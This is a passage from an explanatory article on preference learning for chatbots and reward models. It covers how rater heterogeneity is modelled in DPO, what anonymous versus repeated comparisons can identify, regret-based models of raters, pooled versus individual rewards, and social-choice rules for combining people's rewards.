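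EM-DPO uses expectation-maximisation to infer hidden types of rater and trains a separate chatbot policy for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the result of such methods to an elected committee, because someone still has to decide which policy answers which user. MixDPO, described briefly in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), learns the distribution of sensitivity to differences between replies across the population. If all the sensitivities are positive, it can represent raters who are more or less decisive, but not raters with opposite tastes.

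In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed *variational preference learning*. A network takes several comparisons by the same person and outputs a distribution over a short list of numbers that summarises her tastes. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. The method resembles a hierarchical model, except that a trained network approximates each person's posterior in a single step. It requires data that identify which comparisons came from the same person, and many data sets don't record that.

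### What anonymous comparisons can identify

One anonymous comparison per rater is like one month of gym records. If the result is an even split, the raters may have opposite tastes, or they may all be undecided. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what such data can reveal about a single question. Their model uses three quantities:

- μ is the average direction of preference, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A.
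- τ is lasting disagreement, the variance between people in their own average direction.
- α is the share of responses that express no preference, such as a tie or a refusal, which a forced choice hides.

Anonymous forced choices identify only μ. The other two can take any values that satisfy

$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

With a 70–30 split, μ is 0.4, so τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 and α anything from 0 to 0.6. Developers should respond differently to these possibilities, averaging out random noise, personalising the chatbot if people have lasting differences, and asking for more information if raters had no preference.

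Asking the same person twice identifies τ. Saravanan and colleagues show that two answers from different people disagree more often than two answers from the same person, and that the difference between the two rates is exactly τ/2. In the gym, two random members make different choices 50% of the time, while one member's choices in two months differ 18% of the time. The difference is 0.32, so τ = 0.64. Letting raters abstain identifies α, and combining this with asking the same person twice identifies all three quantities.

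The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through her tastes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her preference will seem firmer than it is. The method may also need too much data, because τ can differ from one question to the next. In the researchers' simulations, at most 64 repeated pairs per question were enough to choose the right response reliably when raters could also abstain. To guarantee a 5% error rate mathematically on one such question, they would need about 9,000 pairs. They haven't tested the method on real raters.

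Even the average reward requires some information about who answered. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't identify the ranking by average reward, and they use pairs of answers from the same person to correct DPO approximately. The correction needs the variance of reward differences across people. For the gym, their formula gives

$$\frac{0.41-0.5^2}{0.25^2}\approx 2.6$$

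where 0.41 is the probability that a member goes in both months. The true variance is 4.8. The formula relies on an approximation that works best when people don't differ much, so it is least accurate where the correction matters most.

If one person of every type answers every question, the average reward can be recovered exactly from the unanimous answers. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types prefer a, given that they agree, are e raised to the sum of their reward differences. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the chatbot directly in this way must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. With ten types who are each undecided, only about 0.2% of comparisons would be unanimous.

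They tried this method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The improvement is modest, and the simulation drew new answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest it may be more practical to fit a separate reward to each type and average them.

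Better questions can also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues argue for richer feedback than pairwise comparisons, such as comparisons of three replies at once. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) shows that carefully designed questions can separate two people's values even when the answers don't show who gave them. It assumes that people answer truthfully and that their values are sums of simple functions, one for each criterion, but ordinary rating data guarantee neither.

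### Whether raters look ahead

Raters may also differ from the standard model in how they allow for the future. In robotics and games, they often compare short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that they judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by *regret*. For a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, with certain transitions and no discounting, it is

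$$\text{regret}=V(s_0)-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V(s_T)\Big]$$

In one example, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. A second clip shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

In the gym example, a developer who assumes the wrong criterion can infer the wrong reward. One clip shows the investor going to the gym for a month, and another shows her skipping it. Going has an immediate reward of −1.5 for her, but it makes her fit later, so skipping has a regret of 3 and going has none. A rater who judges decisions prefers the clip in which she goes 95% of the time. A developer who assumes partial return will infer that going has a reward of 3, which is the enthusiast's reward.

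*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error. The developer has inferred the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is one of the rewards that shaping can produce from the true reward. A machine that maximises it will therefore keep sending the investor to the gym after she starts cycling to work.

Knox and colleagues tested the two criteria with online workers, who learned to steer a delivery van across a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The workers then compared clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model had an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These scores correspond to giving the worker's actual choice a typical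 probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

Neither model predicts individual choices well, but other results also favour regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, workers still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. Both models led to near-optimal driving with all the data, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. The partial-return model did worse than driving at random without the extra comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to help it.

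Everyone in this experiment had learned the same rewards, so it tested how people judge clips, not how their tastes differ. Raters who judge decisions have to predict what follows a clip, so two raters with the same tastes may disagree because only one expects the car to stop in time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Knox and colleagues' and tries to get raters to judge by the criterion that the developer's model assumes.

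### When one reward is enough

Pooling needs much less data than estimating a reward for each person, and it can also be more accurate if people are similar. Suppose members' attendance rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Predicting one member's rate from the average gives a typical error of 10 points, while predicting it from only her own record over the past year gives a typical error of 14. Her record becomes more accurate than the average only after she has been a member for two years. In the gym with regulars and occasional visitors, the average is off by 40 points for everyone, and even one month of a member's own record is more accurate. Partial pooling combines information from the group and the individual, but it requires more computation and an assumption about the population.

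A pooled model can also forecast average responses if the data contain similar changes. Suppose the gym's records include months with a bonus of 1, when attendance was 60%. The pooled model fits those months if the bonus is worth only 0.39 to everyone, and it will correctly forecast 60% the next time the gym offers that bonus. But 0.39 is wrong for every member, and it leads to a forecast of 76% for a bonus of 3, when the true figure is 84%. The same distortion may be one reason why a model with a single type understated households' response to cola prices in the study by Chen and colleagues.

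The largest application of IRL, the Google Maps model of route preferences, uses a pooled reward. According to Rawat and Rust, the model has 360 million parameters and weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Most drivers dislike delays and dead ends, so one detailed reward can help nearly all of them. The improvement in recommended routes shows that pooling works well on existing roads. It is much weaker evidence of how drivers would respond to a new toll, where differences in how they value time and money matter more.

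Evidence on that kind of forecast is scarce. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and find few tests against actual interventions.

One of the best-known tests in economics used Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government chose at random which villages would receive the payments first. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) built a dynamic model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children that allowed for hidden differences between families, and estimated it without data from after the programme began.

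No family in those data had received the subsidy, but the wages that children could earn varied. A child at school gives up that wage, so a payment for attendance works like a lower wage for child labour. Todd and Wolpin used the variation in wages to predict the programme's effects, and their predictions were close to the experimental results. They also used the model to find a different payment schedule that would raise average schooling further at a similar cost. The experiment alone could not have shown this, because no village had tried that schedule.

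This is strong evidence that a reward estimated from choices can predict the response to a new policy. But the test compared average effects, and a model can get those right while being wrong about individual families. The test also doesn't show how much including hidden differences in the model contributed to its success, which would require a comparison with a pooled version of the same model.

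### Combining rewards is a separate decision

Even if an observer knew everyone's reward exactly, shared decisions would still require a rule for weighing one person's reward against another's. The observer could book gym visits for each member separately, but the gym has to choose one set of opening hours. Similarly, a chatbot's developer has to choose one policy on dangerous requests.

In Shirali and colleagues' example with two types of user, reply 2 has the highest average reward, and reply 1 has the highest Borda count. A third rule, which makes the worst-off type as well off as possible, selects reply 3, because both types get a reward of at least 4 from it. All three rules use the same rewards, so estimating them more accurately would not settle which rule is right.

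Choice data do limit which rules make sense. Adding 10 to all of type B's rewards changes none of type B's choices, so an observer can't rule it out from the data. But it makes type A the worst-off under every reply, and the third rule then switches from reply 3 to reply 1. The average reward rises by 5 for every reply, so ranking the replies by average gives the same order as before. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. An observer who wants to favour the worst-off therefore needs more than choice data to tell how well off people are.

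The weights in the sum still have to be chosen. Because estimated rewards are measured relative to each person's own taste shocks, an unweighted average gives more influence to people who choose consistently. If one unit of type A's reward deserves twice the weight of one unit of type B's, reply 1 replaces reply 2 as the best, but neither type's choices can show whether it does.

Shirali and colleagues use equal weights as the natural default, but they call the choice of weights a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who fits one reward to everyone's comparisons also chooses a rule for combining people's preferences, the Borda count, often without intending to. Serving each user according to her own reward avoids some of these conflicts, but somebody must still decide when to do so, especially if her choices affect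 other people or the system can change what she wants.
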